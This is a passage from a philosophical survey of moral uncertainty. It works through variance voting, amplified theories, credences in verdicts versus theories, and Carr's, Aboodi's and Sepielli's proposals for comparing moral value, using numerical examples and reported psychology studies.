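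One can even merge versions that score options differently, provided the merged entry gets the credence-weighted average of their scores. The settlement planner's formula, 15*q* − 5, was such an average. Because the average depends on *q*, it has to be recalculated whenever credence moves from one version to another.

The proof works only if the versions assign the same scores, not just the same verdicts. Gustafsson describes "amplified" theories, which rank every option and every gamble exactly as the original does but multiply all differences in score by some number greater than 1. Suppose that one of Sophie's two utilitarian theories is the other with its scores doubled. Killing then has the higher expected score, by (0.3 × 9) + (0.3 × 18) − (0.4 × 20) = 0.1, so she should kill. Amplified theories make sense only if there is a universal scale on which all theories measure moral value.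 Gustafsson doubts that there is one. He adds that even if there were, nobody would have any reason to prefer one amplification to another, since the usual arguments for utilitarianism do not support any particular size of score.

### Variance voting

When theories lack a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting. For each theory, one subtracts the mean score from each option's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the theory's scores. This gives every theory's scores the same variance, and one then weights them by credence.

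The aim is to give theories "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends on one's credence in it and not on the units of its scores. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence. If one plots each theory's scores as a point in space, its distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. Equalising the variances therefore puts all the theories equally far from having no influence.

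Ted Lockhart earlier proposed equalising the theories' best and worst scores instead. MacAskill and colleagues object with an example in which a woman can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst possible score is for forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If each theory's worst score across all possible choices is set equal to the other's, lying is as bad on the ban as the agony of 10 billion people is on utilitarianism, and her 1% credence is enough to forbid the lie. Variance voting gives the ban less influence because the ban puts almost every option at one of two extremes, so its scores have a large variance for their range.

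Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference to variance voting if one rescales each theory separately, because the copies get identical rescaled scores. Nor does amplification, since dividing by the standard deviation removes it. But the result can depend on grouping when versions disagree. Suppose that two forms of utilitarianism, U1 and U2, share a scale, while a deontological theory D has a scale of its own:

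| | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| U2 | 0.3 | −8 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | worse | better |

With only two options, rescaling always gives +1 to the option a theory ranks higher and −1 to the other, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. If one rescales the three theories separately, B wins, because U2 and D, which favor B, have a combined credence of 0.7, while U1, which favors A, has 0.3.

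Now suppose we merge U1 and U2 before rescaling. The merged theory gives A a score of ((0.3 × 10) + (0.3 × −8)) / 0.6 = 1, and B a score of 0. Rescaling turns this slight preference for A into +1 for A and −1 for B, weighted by the full utilitarian credence of 0.6. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although no credence or original score has changed.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) suggests merging comparable theories first for artificial agents. MacAskill and colleagues reject merging because gaining credence in a theory can then make the outcome worse by that theory's own standards. In this case, if the person dropped U2 and kept the other credences in proportion, U1 would have 3/7 and D 4/7, and B would win. So A wins only because the person has some credence in U2, which prefers B.

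Separate rescaling avoids that result but ignores the common scale, treating U1's preference of 10 and U2's preference of 8 as equally strong. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour rescaling comparable theories together, by a single factor based on all their scores. The four utilitarian scores of 10, 0, −8 and 0 have a standard deviation of about 6.4. Once they are divided by this, the utilitarian theories together favour A by only (3 − 2.4) / 6.4, or about 0.09, while D favours B by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so B wins easily. This seems the most sensible of the three treatments, since U1 and U2 nearly cancel out on their own scale, but it doesn't entirely avoid the counting problem. If U1 were listed twice, with credence 0.15 each time, the pooled standard deviation would fall from 6.38 to 6.32, unless the scores were weighted by credence.

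Variance voting has a similar problem with counting options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories whose scores for four options both have a variance of 54. When they divide the last option into two equivalent ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal say. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the parts of a divided option share the size of the whole. They see no way to rescue My Favourite Theory like this. The versions of a theory already share its credence, as the parts of an option share its size, but My Favourite Theory goes by the largest single credence instead of adding the versions' credences together.

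### Equal weights by default

The proof about identical copies applies only to people who divide a credence they already have, not to someone who has no particular credences and gives every entry on the list equal weight. With utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics on the list, each gets 1/3. If utilitarianism is split into total and average utilitarianism, each of the four entries gets 1/4, and the utilitarian share rises to 1/2. With 24 versions of utilitarianism and one each of the other two theories, the utilitarian share would be 24/26, or 92%.

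The new entries can change a decision even if they are exact copies. In Sophie's choice, with the same scores of 9 and 20 but equal weight on each entry, killing trails by 5.5 when the list has one utilitarian entry and one non-consequentialist entry. Adding a second, identical utilitarian entry reduces the gap to about 0.7, and adding a third puts killing ahead by 1.75, so someone could reverse the recommendation by listing the same theory three times.

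A partial remedy is to divide the weight equally among families first and then within each family, so that splitting utilitarianism leaves its total share at 1/3. But the weights then depend on how theories are grouped into families, and someone has to defend that grouping. If the first division were between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories, utilitarianism would get 1/2, and deontology and virtue ethics 1/4 each. A deontological theory and its consequentialized counterpart could also be listed in different families, which would give weight to the same set of verdicts twice.

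### Three tests of sameness

Two theories might count as one if they have the same verdicts, the same scores or the same explanation of what makes acts right. The appropriate test depends on how the list is used.

My Favourite Option can treat two versions as one theory if they agree about what is permitted in the choice at hand, because it uses no other information about them. My Favourite Theory needs agreement over a wider range of choices. Otherwise, two versions could count as one theory in one decision and as two in the next, which could change the person's favourite theory. Gustafsson and Torpman require agreement across the choices a person might actually face. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, sets a stricter standard by defining a theory as a function that orders the options in every possible decision situation. By that standard, Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism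 are separate theories if they disagree about any possible case, even one she is sure she will never face.

Under expected choiceworthiness, two versions count as one theory only if they assign the same scores, because amplifying a theory can change the result without changing any of its verdicts. For a single decision, the versions need only agree on the differences in score between the available options. The settlement planner could therefore merge two forms of total utilitarianism that disagree about animals, because animals play no part in the choice between plans A and B. Variance voting is less demanding when it rescales each theory separately. A theory and its amplified counterpart then count as the same, because rescaling removes the only difference between them.

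Whether two theories give the same explanation matters when a person is describing her doubts or expects to learn more. MacAskill notes that a theory may include an account of the nature of value as well as its scores. Two theories with identical scores can therefore depend on different arguments. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 in a Kantian theory, 0.2 in rule consequentialism and 0.6 in act utilitarianism. The Kantian and rule consequentialist theories both forbid David, the transplant surgeon, to kill his healthy patient, and they give all his options the same scores. When she advises David, she can treat these two theories as one entry with a credence of 0.4.

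She then hears an argument against consequentialism that she finds convincing. Suppose she was three times as likely to find it convincing if the Kantian theory is true as if either of the others is. By Bayes' theorem, her credences become 0.43 in the Kantian theory, 0.14 in rule consequentialism and 0.43 in act utilitarianism. Her credence that David must not kill therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.57. If she had kept only the merged entry and forgotten how she divided it, her new credence that he must not kill could be anywhere from 0.4, if the entry had been all rule consequentialism, to 0.67, if it had been all Kantian.

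## Doubt about particular cases

The rules discussed so far derive a judgement about an act from credences in theories, but people's doubts often begin with the act itself. Suppose that Ruth's dying father asks whether her brother has stopped drinking. He hasn't, and Ruth wonders whether she may say that he has. She knows how her father would take either answer, so her doubt is moral, not factual. She might say that she is about 70% confident that the lie would be wrong, but have no idea how confident she is in deontology.

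Cases like this suggest an argument against the standard model. People often doubt verdicts, which are claims that particular acts are right or wrong, and many of these people have no credences in moral theories. The standard model represents them as having such credences, so it misdescribes them.

### From theories to verdicts and back

People clearly have doubts about what is right in particular cases. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, points to newspaper columns and radio phone-ins, some decades old, in which people ask what they owe abusive parents or what is fair between partners with unequal incomes.

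It is harder to show that these people have no credences in theories, because people can believe things they have never put into words. Ruth may never have heard of deontology and still think that lying is wrong whatever good it does. But for her to have a credence of 0.4 in deontology, her attitudes to lies, promises, trolley cases and everything else would have to fit together as if she gave that much credence to one view covering them all. Her doubt about a single lie is no evidence that her attitudes fit together in this way.

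A defender of the model can reply that credences in theories imply credences in verdicts, so the model already covers Ruth. By the law of total probability,

*c*(the lie is wrong) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *c*(the lie is wrong | *t*), summing over every theory *t* in *T*,

where the last term is her credence that the lie is wrong on the assumption that *t* is true. Someone with 0.7 credence in a theory that condemns the lie and 0.3 in one that permits it must be 0.7 confident that the lie is wrong.

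But the 0.7 doesn't determine credences in the theories. If Ruth's credences in verdicts obey the laws of probability, some distribution over complete theories of Lloyd's kind will always match them. Usually infinitely many will, and choosing one gives Ruth opinions she doesn't have. So the argument succeeds against the model as a description of people like her. It is weaker against the model as a guide to action, because when all the matching distributions recommend the same act, it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

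Credences in verdicts also limit credences in theories, because nobody can coherently be more confident in a theory than in a verdict it implies. Suppose that all of Alice's 0.6 credence in utilitarianism is in Bentham's version, which requires David, the transplant surgeon, to kill his healthy patient if that would produce the most pleasure. Then she can be at most 0.4 confident that David must not do it. Most people are far more confident than that. If Alice is 95% sure, her credence in Bentham's theory can't exceed 0.05. Philosophers who reject theories because of cases like David's are reasoning from the verdict to the theory.

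Someone can even be certain of a verdict while evenly divided between theories that seem to disagree about it. Podgorski's example in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* is Heloise, an ethics professor with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories of value, A and B. An honest angel who knows what is good brings her a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from a squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. Theory A assigns a score of 1 to releasing an azzip and −2 to releasing a buzzip, and Theory B reverses the scores.

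Heloise should obviously open the box. If Theory A is true, the angel has brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip, so opening the box scores 1 either way, while leaving it closed scores 0. But if she treats the two creatures as equally likely whichever theory is true, opening the box has an expected score of −0.5 on both theories, and she would wrongly leave it closed. To avoid this mistake, she needs credences about the contents given each theory, which her credences of 0.5 in each theory do not include.

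The same thing can happen without angels. Podgorski also describes Ulrikke, a wise friend who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. Someone who trusts her judgement could be confident that helping her is worthwhile but have no idea which theory explains why.

### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have only recently begun to study moral uncertainty as philosophers define it. Theisen and Germar (*Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, 2024) developed a questionnaire to separate it from uncertainty about the facts. Nine philosophers who had published on the subject checked the questions. The researchers then asked each participant to name a moral issue they were unsure about and answer the questions with that issue in mind. The answers of 265 people fell into three groups. Two concerned facts (missing information and unclear consequences), and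 the third concerned the moral question itself.

Another 402 people each read eight scenarios in which the researchers varied how certain the facts were and how strongly values conflicted. The same three groups emerged. Making the facts less certain raised the scores for factual uncertainty, and adding a conflict of values raised the scores for moral uncertainty. Each change also had a smaller effect on the other kind of score, partly because the questions measured how unsure people were overall as well as what they were unsure about.

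Theisen concludes from these results that ordinary people's moral uncertainty consists mainly of conflict between moral demands, and less of choosing between separate claims such as "utilitarianism is true". This only indirectly supports the view that people like Ruth have no credences in theories, because the eight scenarios produced doubt by setting values against each other and so were unlikely to reveal doubts about theories. Theisen suggests testing for doubts about separate claims in future work.

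In two more studies in the dissertation, Theisen asked what people think they are unsure of when they have such doubts. In the first, the most common interpretation was ambivalence, meaning being pulled in two directions rather than not knowing some fact. After Theisen reworded the answers to sharpen this contrast, fewer people chose ambivalence, and in more than two thirds of the responses, participants took the doubt to be about their own values or their culture's. Participants most often said that the aim of resolving such a doubt would be to learn about themselves and their own views.

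These findings raise a problem for credences in verdicts as well as in theories. If Ruth is simply torn, "70% confident that the lie is wrong" may misdescribe her as badly as "70% confident in deontology". A doubt about her own values is easier to express as a credence, because there is a fact about what she values. The change in answers after the rewording suggests that many participants had no settled view of what their doubt was about.

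None of this shows how people choose when they are morally unsure. Theisen, Germar and Funke (2021), in *Taking moral uncertainty into account*, planned a study closer to that question. In an earlier experiment, they had found signs that the effect of moral uncertainty on people's evaluation of an act depended on how probable they thought consequentialism was. To try to replicate this, they designed a simpler experiment in which participants would fill in a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes and then rate the options in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

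Theisen also discusses experiments by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), who offered people intermediate options in dilemmas of this kind. Many participants preferred a compromise to either extreme, and they adjusted it when the number of people saved or sacrificed changed. They may have been hedging between theories, or they may have been certain that the compromise was morally best. The experiments did not measure participants' confidence separately from the importance they gave to each moral demand, so the results don't show which explanation is correct. In 2024, Theisen concluded that psychologists still had no theory of how people choose under moral uncertainty.

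In the dissertation's last experiment, 251 participants each went through a list of 39 acts, picked five that they morally rejected, and read about people who had done them. They rated how much blame each person deserved, then rated it again after learning that the person had sincerely held a mistaken moral view. Blame fell only when the person had examined the view responsibly and the available moral evidence was biased, and even then the drop was not significantly larger than in a control trial with no such information. This fits Harman's claim that false moral beliefs do not excuse. But the people in the stories were certain of their views, so the result may not apply to someone who acts while in doubt.

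### Two verdicts and two theories

Suppose Ruth is also 0.2 confident that it would be wrong for Edward to divert the runaway trolley onto the side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. A modeller represents her with two theories: a strict deontology that condemns both the lie and the diversion, and a utilitarianism that condemns neither. In this model, each act is wrong if and only if deontology is true, so her credence in deontology must be 0.7 to match her opinion about the lie and 0.2 to match her opinion about the trolley. No pair of credences in the two theories can match both opinions, even though she can coherently hold both.

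The limit applies generally to theories that give a definite verdict on every case. One can write each theory's verdicts as a row of 1s and 0s, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The deontology above has the row (1, 1) and the utilitarianism has (0, 0). A person's credences that the acts are wrong are then the average of the rows, weighted by her credences in the theories. With 0.6 in deontology, Ruth would get (0.6, 0.6). Any other division of her credence between the two theories also gives two equal numbers, so this list cannot yield (0.7, 0.2).

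Credences over a short list of theories allow only a few levels of confidence about whether an act is wrong. Suppose Alice has 0.6 credence in one theory and 0.4 in another, and both give definite verdicts. Her credence that any given act is wrong must then be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, and she can't be 90% sure of any moral claim. With *n* theories, there are at most 2ⁿ levels of confidence, one for each set of theories on which an act might be wrong, so three theories allow at most eight.

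A modeller can always avoid the limit by adding theories. Ruth's two opinions fit credences of 0.2 in the strict deontology, 0.3 in the utilitarianism and 0.5 in a milder deontology that forbids the lie but allows the diversion. In general, *n* cases never require more than *n* + 1 theories, so eleven theories are enough to match any credences about ten acts. But a modeller who chooses theories to match those ten credences learns nothing about what the person thinks of an eleventh act.

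The modeller could instead drop the assumption that theories have definite verdicts. Suppose Ruth has 0.5 credence in each theory. She is certain that the lie is wrong if deontology is true and 40% confident that it is wrong if utilitarianism is true, perhaps because deceiving her father might do harm that she has overlooked. The model then gives a credence of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7 that the lie is wrong. If she is 40% confident that the diversion is wrong on deontology and certain that it is permissible on utilitarianism, the model gives 0.2 for the trolley case. Both figures match her credences exactly, but they depend mostly on the conditional credences, which cannot be derived from her 0.5 credence in each theory.

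Credences in verdicts leave something out as well. Ruth's 0.7 and 0.2 do not determine how likely she thinks it is that both acts are wrong. That can't exceed 0.2, her credence that the diversion is wrong, and it can be as low as 0. The table gives the two extremes:

| | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both acts are wrong | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only the lie is wrong | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Only the diversion is wrong | 0.2 | 0 |
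| Neither act is wrong | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overlap doesn't matter if she is deciding only about the lie, but it does when she learns something about one act that might bear on the other.

### Carr's alternative

A credence that an act is wrong is not enough to guide a choice, because it leaves open how wrong the act would be. Carr's version of the model, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, accounts for this without a list of theories. People distribute their credence over hypotheses about how much moral value each option actually has, meaning the value set by whichever moral theory is correct. A person can have opinions about that value without knowing which theory is correct, just as she can estimate the height of a city's tallest building without knowing which building it is.

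If *V*(*a*) is the actual moral value of act *a*, its expected value is

EV(*a*) = Σ *c*(*V*(*a*) = *v*) × *v*, summing over every value *v* that the act might have.

The numbers need a zero and a unit. Two fixed points set both, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale. For Ruth, 0 could be the value of a morally neutral act, such as leaning slightly to the left, and −1 the value of breaking a promise to meet a friend for coffee.

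Suppose telling Ruth's father the truth has a value of −3, because it would distress him. Ruth has a credence of 0.3 that lying to him would be a kindness worth 6, a credence of 0.5 that it would be a moderate wrong worth −4, and a credence of 0.2 that deceiving a dying man is a serious wrong worth −20. The expected value of the lie is (0.3 × 6) + (0.5 × −4) + (0.2 × −20) = −4.2, so she should tell the truth. If she thought the lie was at worst a moderate wrong, her credence that it is wrong would still be 0.7, but its expected value would be (0.3 × 6) + (0.7 × −4) = −1, and she should lie.

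The formal model counts any function that scores the options as a theory, so someone might object that Carr's hypotheses are theories too. Carr answers that they are rival claims about a single quantity, the acts' actual value, whereas utilitarianism and Kantianism each have their own scale. Someone who is unsure whether it is 10 or 20 degrees outside does not need an exchange rate between the two possibilities. The hypotheses can also be much less specific than theories. A Kantian and a rule consequentialist could agree that Ruth's lie has a value of −4, a hypothesis that leaves open which of them is right and why.

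### Where the common unit comes from

This answer shows that the sum makes sense once a person has credences about values on one scale. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts this but asks how anyone could justifiably arrive at such credences. His character Extani can't decide whether he may eat fish. Extani is torn between the theories of W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, and the utilitarian Peter Singer, and he has no justified way to compare the scores the two theories give.

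Aboodi then changes the case so that it no longer involves credences in theories. The new character, Extani*, finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of a function F1, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends doing the same with F2. He divides his credence between the two functions without thinking about the theories behind them. He still has no reason to believe that one unit of F1 is worth one unit of F2, so adding their scores would be as arbitrary as before. Aboodi thinks this problem is typical when people are unsure because experts or peers disagree.

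His repair is to look at people whose uncertainty comes from their own conflicting intuitions. Inti feels that the suffering of animals is negligible compared with human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She first assumes that the feeling is right and gives eating the fish a value of 1, with 0 for a neutral act. On that scale, avoiding the fish is −1, because she craves it. Then she assumes that the feeling is wrong and scores both options again in the same unit:

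| | Animal suffering is negligible | Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 |
| Avoid the fish | −1 | −1 |

With equal credence in each column, eating the fish has an expected value of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −6) = −2.5, and avoiding it has −1, so she should avoid it. The comparison is justified because Inti built both columns herself and used the same unit in each. It would be equally justified if she thought of each column as a theory or a family of theories. So Aboodi successfully defends Carr's proposal in cases like Inti's, but the defence weakens the claim that the proposal works because it avoids theories.

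Which option Inti should choose depends on what she holds fixed. She assumes that the frustration of missing a meal she craves is equally bad in both columns. Suppose "negligible" means the fish's suffering counts for a hundredth as much in the first column as in the second. If she held the badness of that suffering fixed instead, she would have to multiply every score in the first column by 100. Eating would then have an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −6) = 47, and avoiding would have (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × −1) = −50.5. She should now eat the fish, although her doubts are the same. Choosing two fixed points therefore does not solve the comparison problem unless the person has reason to think the distance between them is the same on every hypothesis. Inti says that her evidence decisively supports keeping the frustration fixed, and Aboodi's repair relies on her being right about that.

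### Sepielli's comparisons between acts

Andrew Sepielli's *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009) proposed an earlier version of the model that also doesn't use credences in complete theories. Its hypotheses are "practical comparatives", claims that one act is better than another. This requires less of Ruth than Carr's version, because she can think that the truth is better than the lie without having an opinion about the value of either on its own.

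But the order alone is not enough, because following the likelier comparison each time can lead her in a circle, as My Favourite Option can. Sepielli therefore also needs to know how much two acts differ if a given comparative is true, and he needs those differences to be comparable across comparatives.

Sepielli's first solution was to use a ranking that the person is sure of, whatever the answer to her question. He later illustrated it with factory-farmed meat in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. Someone is certain that (A) harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers is slightly better than (B) buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat, and that B is far better than (C) paying for cruelty to humans. Buying factory-farmed meat would slightly raise farm workers' wages. She is unsure whether it is morally equivalent to A, because of the wages, or to C, because cruelty to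 animals may be as bad as cruelty to humans. If A, B and C have values of 0, −1 and −100, a credence of 0.1 that buying the meat is equivalent to C gives it an expected value of −10, which is worse than the alternative's −1.

Toby Ord and Brian Hedden showed that a shared ranking can't justify these numbers. Two hypotheses can agree that A is better than B and B better than C, and agree on the ratio of the two gaps, even if the gaps are larger on one hypothesis than on the other. Sepielli adds an example with five acts, A to E. Suppose, for illustration, that the gaps between neighbouring acts are 1, 1, 4 and 4 on one theory, and 4, 4, 1 and 1 on another. The theories agree that the first two gaps are equal and that the last two are equal. Multiplying the first theory's scores by 4 makes the A–B gaps match, but its last two gaps become 16, compared with 1 on the second theory. Dividing its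 scores by 4 makes the D–E gaps match, but its first two gaps become 1/4, compared with 4 on the second.

Sepielli now thinks that the comparison can be part of what a person has in mind when she has a moral doubt. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be mild. The two hypotheses she is considering therefore assign the same value to cruelty to humans, and a pair that did not would fail to describe her doubt.

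This gives Inti some support for holding the human side of her comparison fixed. The explanation works best for someone whose views change on one question against a stable background. It is little help to Extani, who took his hypotheses from two philosophers and has no such background connecting them. Sepielli grants that in many cases the comparisons may be impossible, or too rough to be useful. So the important difference is between doubts people form themselves and doubts they adopt from others, and either kind can be about theories or about acts.

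### Carrying a lesson from one case to another

Suppose a friend later convinces Ruth that Edward must not divert the trolley. If her credences were those in the "least overlap" column of the earlier table, her credence that the lie is wrong would fall from 0.7 to 0, because in that column the two acts are never both wrong. If they were those in the "most overlap" column, it would rise to 1, because there the diversion is wrong only if the lie is too. Her two original credences are the same in both columns, so on their own they don't determine what her new credence about the lie should be.

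A list of theories contains these links and stores them compactly. Without theories, Ruth would need a credence for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations of verdicts to record every link among her verdicts on 20 acts. With three theories, she needs three credences and each theory's verdict on each act. She can also apply the theories to a new act if they are specific enough to imply a verdict on it.

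Such links can also come from principles that are not complete theories. Sepielli gives the example of the Doctrine of Double Effect, which says roughly that it is worse to intend harm as a means than to foresee it as a side effect. Many people use it to explain why one must not push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push him, but not certain, because there may be another reason not to.

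Suppose a woman has 0.5 credence in the doctrine. She is certain that pushing is wrong if the doctrine is true, and has 0.4 credence that it is wrong if the doctrine is false. Her overall credence that pushing is wrong is therefore 0.7. If an argument persuades her that the doctrine is false, that credence falls to 0.4. The same argument would change her mind about other cases in which someone uses harm as a means, such as David's. A record of her separate verdicts would not show why these opinions should change together.

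Particularists would say that such links are often unreliable. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from a friend normally gives you a reason to return it to her. But if you then discover that she stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you no longer have that reason at all. On this view, Ruth can't infer from the wrongness of one lie that there is any reason against telling another. She has to judge each case separately, and a theory that fits the cases she has already judged may mislead her about the next.

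Dancy's example shows that a simple principle about borrowed books has exceptions, but it leaves open whether a better principle could cover them. A defender of principles might say that people have a reason to return things only to those entitled to have them. The particularist replies that this new principle will have exceptions too. Either way, particularists can accept that people learn from cases. If a feature usually counts against an act, that is some evidence that it will do so again, even if its significance can change.

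Credences can represent a link of that weaker kind. Suppose that Ruth is 0.7 confident that lying to her father is wrong, and 0.7 confident that a similar lie to a sick friend is wrong. She then becomes certain that the lie to her father is wrong. Her credence about the friend should rise to 1 if a single principle covers both lies, and stay at 0.7 if the two cases are unrelated. If she thinks there is an even chance that the same reasons settle both cases or that the cases are unrelated, it should rise to (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85. To get that answer, she needs a view about how far the two lies resemble each other in the ways that matter. Her credences in the two verdicts would not supply that view, nor would a short list of theories with definite verdicts on both lies.

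## Doubt about which considerations matter

To judge how closely the lie to her father resembles the lie to her friend, Ruth needs some idea of which features of a lie matter. She may wonder whether it matters that her father asked her directly, or that he will die before he can find out. Such doubts about considerations are more general than a doubt about one lie, because a single consideration can bear on many acts. But a person can have them without holding a view about any complete moral theory.

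### Factors and foundations

Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, distinguishes the considerations that make acts right or wrong, which he calls factors, from the foundations that explain why those factors matter. In his example, someone can save a drowning person only by rowing out in a boat. Saving a life is a factor in favour of rowing out. If the only boat belongs to somebody else, the owner's property rights are a factor against taking it. If the drowning person is the rower's wife, he may also have a special obligation to her.

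Kagan sorts the plausible factors into four groups: good results, special obligations, constraints such as the prohibition on harming people, and options, which let people pursue their own projects when doing the most good would require a great sacrifice. Foundational theories are attempts to explain why some list of factors is correct. Contractarians say the correct factors are those rational bargainers would agree on under suitable conditions, while rule consequentialists say they are those that would lead to the best results.

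Two people can agree about the factors and disagree about the foundation, or the other way round. So the rower can doubt whether property rights count against taking the boat without having an opinion about rational bargainers. Philosophers often test a factor against their intuitions about examples and leave the foundation open. Kagan doubts that this method is enough, because intuitions may not determine exactly what a factor covers or how much it weighs.

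Someone can be unsure about a moral consideration in several ways. She may be unsure whether there is any constraint against harming people. Or she may be sure there is one, but not know whether it forbids doing harm or only intending it, or whether saving five lives would override it. She may also agree that people should usually keep promises but wonder whether a promise has weight of its own, or matters only because breaking it tends to make things worse.

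The distinction creates a problem for lists of famous theories. Kagan thinks that utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory, which textbooks present as rivals, answer different questions. Utilitarians say which factor matters, contractarians say what explains the factors, and virtue theorists say that we should evaluate character traits before acts or rules. He concludes that one could accept all three, although filling in the details might reveal conflicts. A person who gives each a credence of 1/3 therefore treats three claims that may be compatible as mutually exclusive.

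Rule utilitarianism shows that a single entry can be ambiguous. Kagan classifies it as utilitarian in its foundation but deontological in its factors, because the best rules would probably give weight to promises, constraints and results. If Alice's 0.6 credence in utilitarianism is about foundations, it leaves open whether she thinks a promise has any weight of its own.

### The doctor and the chimpanzee

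William MacAskill and Toby Ord describe a case in which only one consideration is in doubt. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She can give it all to either patient or split it between them. She is certain that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, but she thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

| | Human welfare | Chimpanzee welfare | Value if chimpanzees count fully | Value if they do not count | Expected value |
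|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Splitting the drug has a much higher expected value than either alternative, even if the credences aren't exactly even. If *p* is the doctor's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, the expected value is 49 + 49*p* for splitting, 50 for treating only the human, and 100*p* for treating only the chimpanzee. Splitting is therefore best whenever *p* is between 1/49 and 49/51, or roughly 2% and 96%.

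The doctor could have a credence of 1 in utilitarianism and still face this problem, so dividing her credence between utilitarianism and deontology would leave out the only doubt that affects her choice. As in Go Vegan, the formal model can treat the two answers about the animal as two theories, but the modeller has to derive those theories from the doctor's doubt.

Like Inti, the doctor can measure both columns in the same unit, because she is sure what human welfare is worth.

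### How the combinations multiply

Most people have more than one doubt of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common sense seems to give moral significance to the differences between doing and allowing, between intending and foreseeing, and between people nearby and people far away. Suppose a woman is unsure whether each of these three differences matters. She is also unsure whether animals count, whether future people count as much as present ones, whether equality matters in itself, whether beauty has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, whether promises matter in themselves, whether she owes more to her family than to strangers, and whether she may put her own projects first.

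These ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. A classical utilitarian holds one of them, with yes to animals and future people and no to the other eight. Even a list of twenty theories, each with a definite answer to every question, would cover less than 2% of the combinations. Many of the rest are unappealing, and some may be incoherent, but others are views that people hold. The ten questions also leave out any considerations nobody has thought of yet.

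Two of the questions are enough to show what goes wrong with a short list:

| | Animals count | Animals do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Doing harm is worse than allowing it | Animal-rights view | Traditional Kantianism |
| Doing harm is no worse than allowing it | Utilitarianism | Utilitarianism for humans only |

Suppose the woman's list contains only utilitarianism, at 0.6, and traditional Kantianism, at 0.4. She is then 0.6 confident that animals count and 0.4 confident that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If she becomes certain that animals count, she must give up Kantianism, and with it any credence that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

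Weaker evidence has a similar effect. Suppose she learns something about hens that is three times as likely if animals count as if they do not. Her credence in utilitarianism rises to 1.8/2.2, or 0.82, and her credence that doing harm is worse falls from 0.4 to 0.18, although hens have nothing to do with whether doing harm is worse. If she had spread her credence over all four views and treated the two questions as independent, it would have stayed at 0.4.

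A full set of credences over the 1,024 combinations takes 1,023 numbers, since the last one follows from the others. If all ten questions were independent, ten numbers would be enough. Neither extreme is realistic. Someone persuaded that promises matter in themselves has some reason to take other constraints more seriously too, so the questions are not independent.

Foundations can supply these links. Suppose the woman gives equal credence to a contractarian and a consequentialist foundation. She is 0.9 confident that promises have weight of their own if the foundation is contractarian, and 0.2 confident if it is consequentialist. She has the same credences about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and she treats the two questions as independent once the foundation is settled. Her overall credence in each claim is 0.55. If she becomes certain that promises have weight of their own,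 her credence that doing harm is worse rises to 0.77. With two foundations and ten considerations, this method needs only 21 numbers. The named theories now link the considerations and no longer have to determine every answer.

### Credences over weights

A choice may depend on how much a consideration matters, as well as on whether it matters. Suppose Nora has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, then hears that a food bank is short of volunteers. Going to the food bank would do 10 units more good, even after counting the friend's inconvenience. Nora has a credence of 0.6 that a promise like hers has a weight of its own, equal to 20 units of good, and a credence of 0.4 that it has none. The expected weight of the promise is 12 units, which is more than 10, so she should keep it.

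If the considerations add up, this method works for any number of them. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the doubts are connected. The woman with ten doubts could therefore make a single decision using ten expected weights and ignore the 1,024 combinations. She would need the combinations only to work out how learning about one consideration should change her view of the others.

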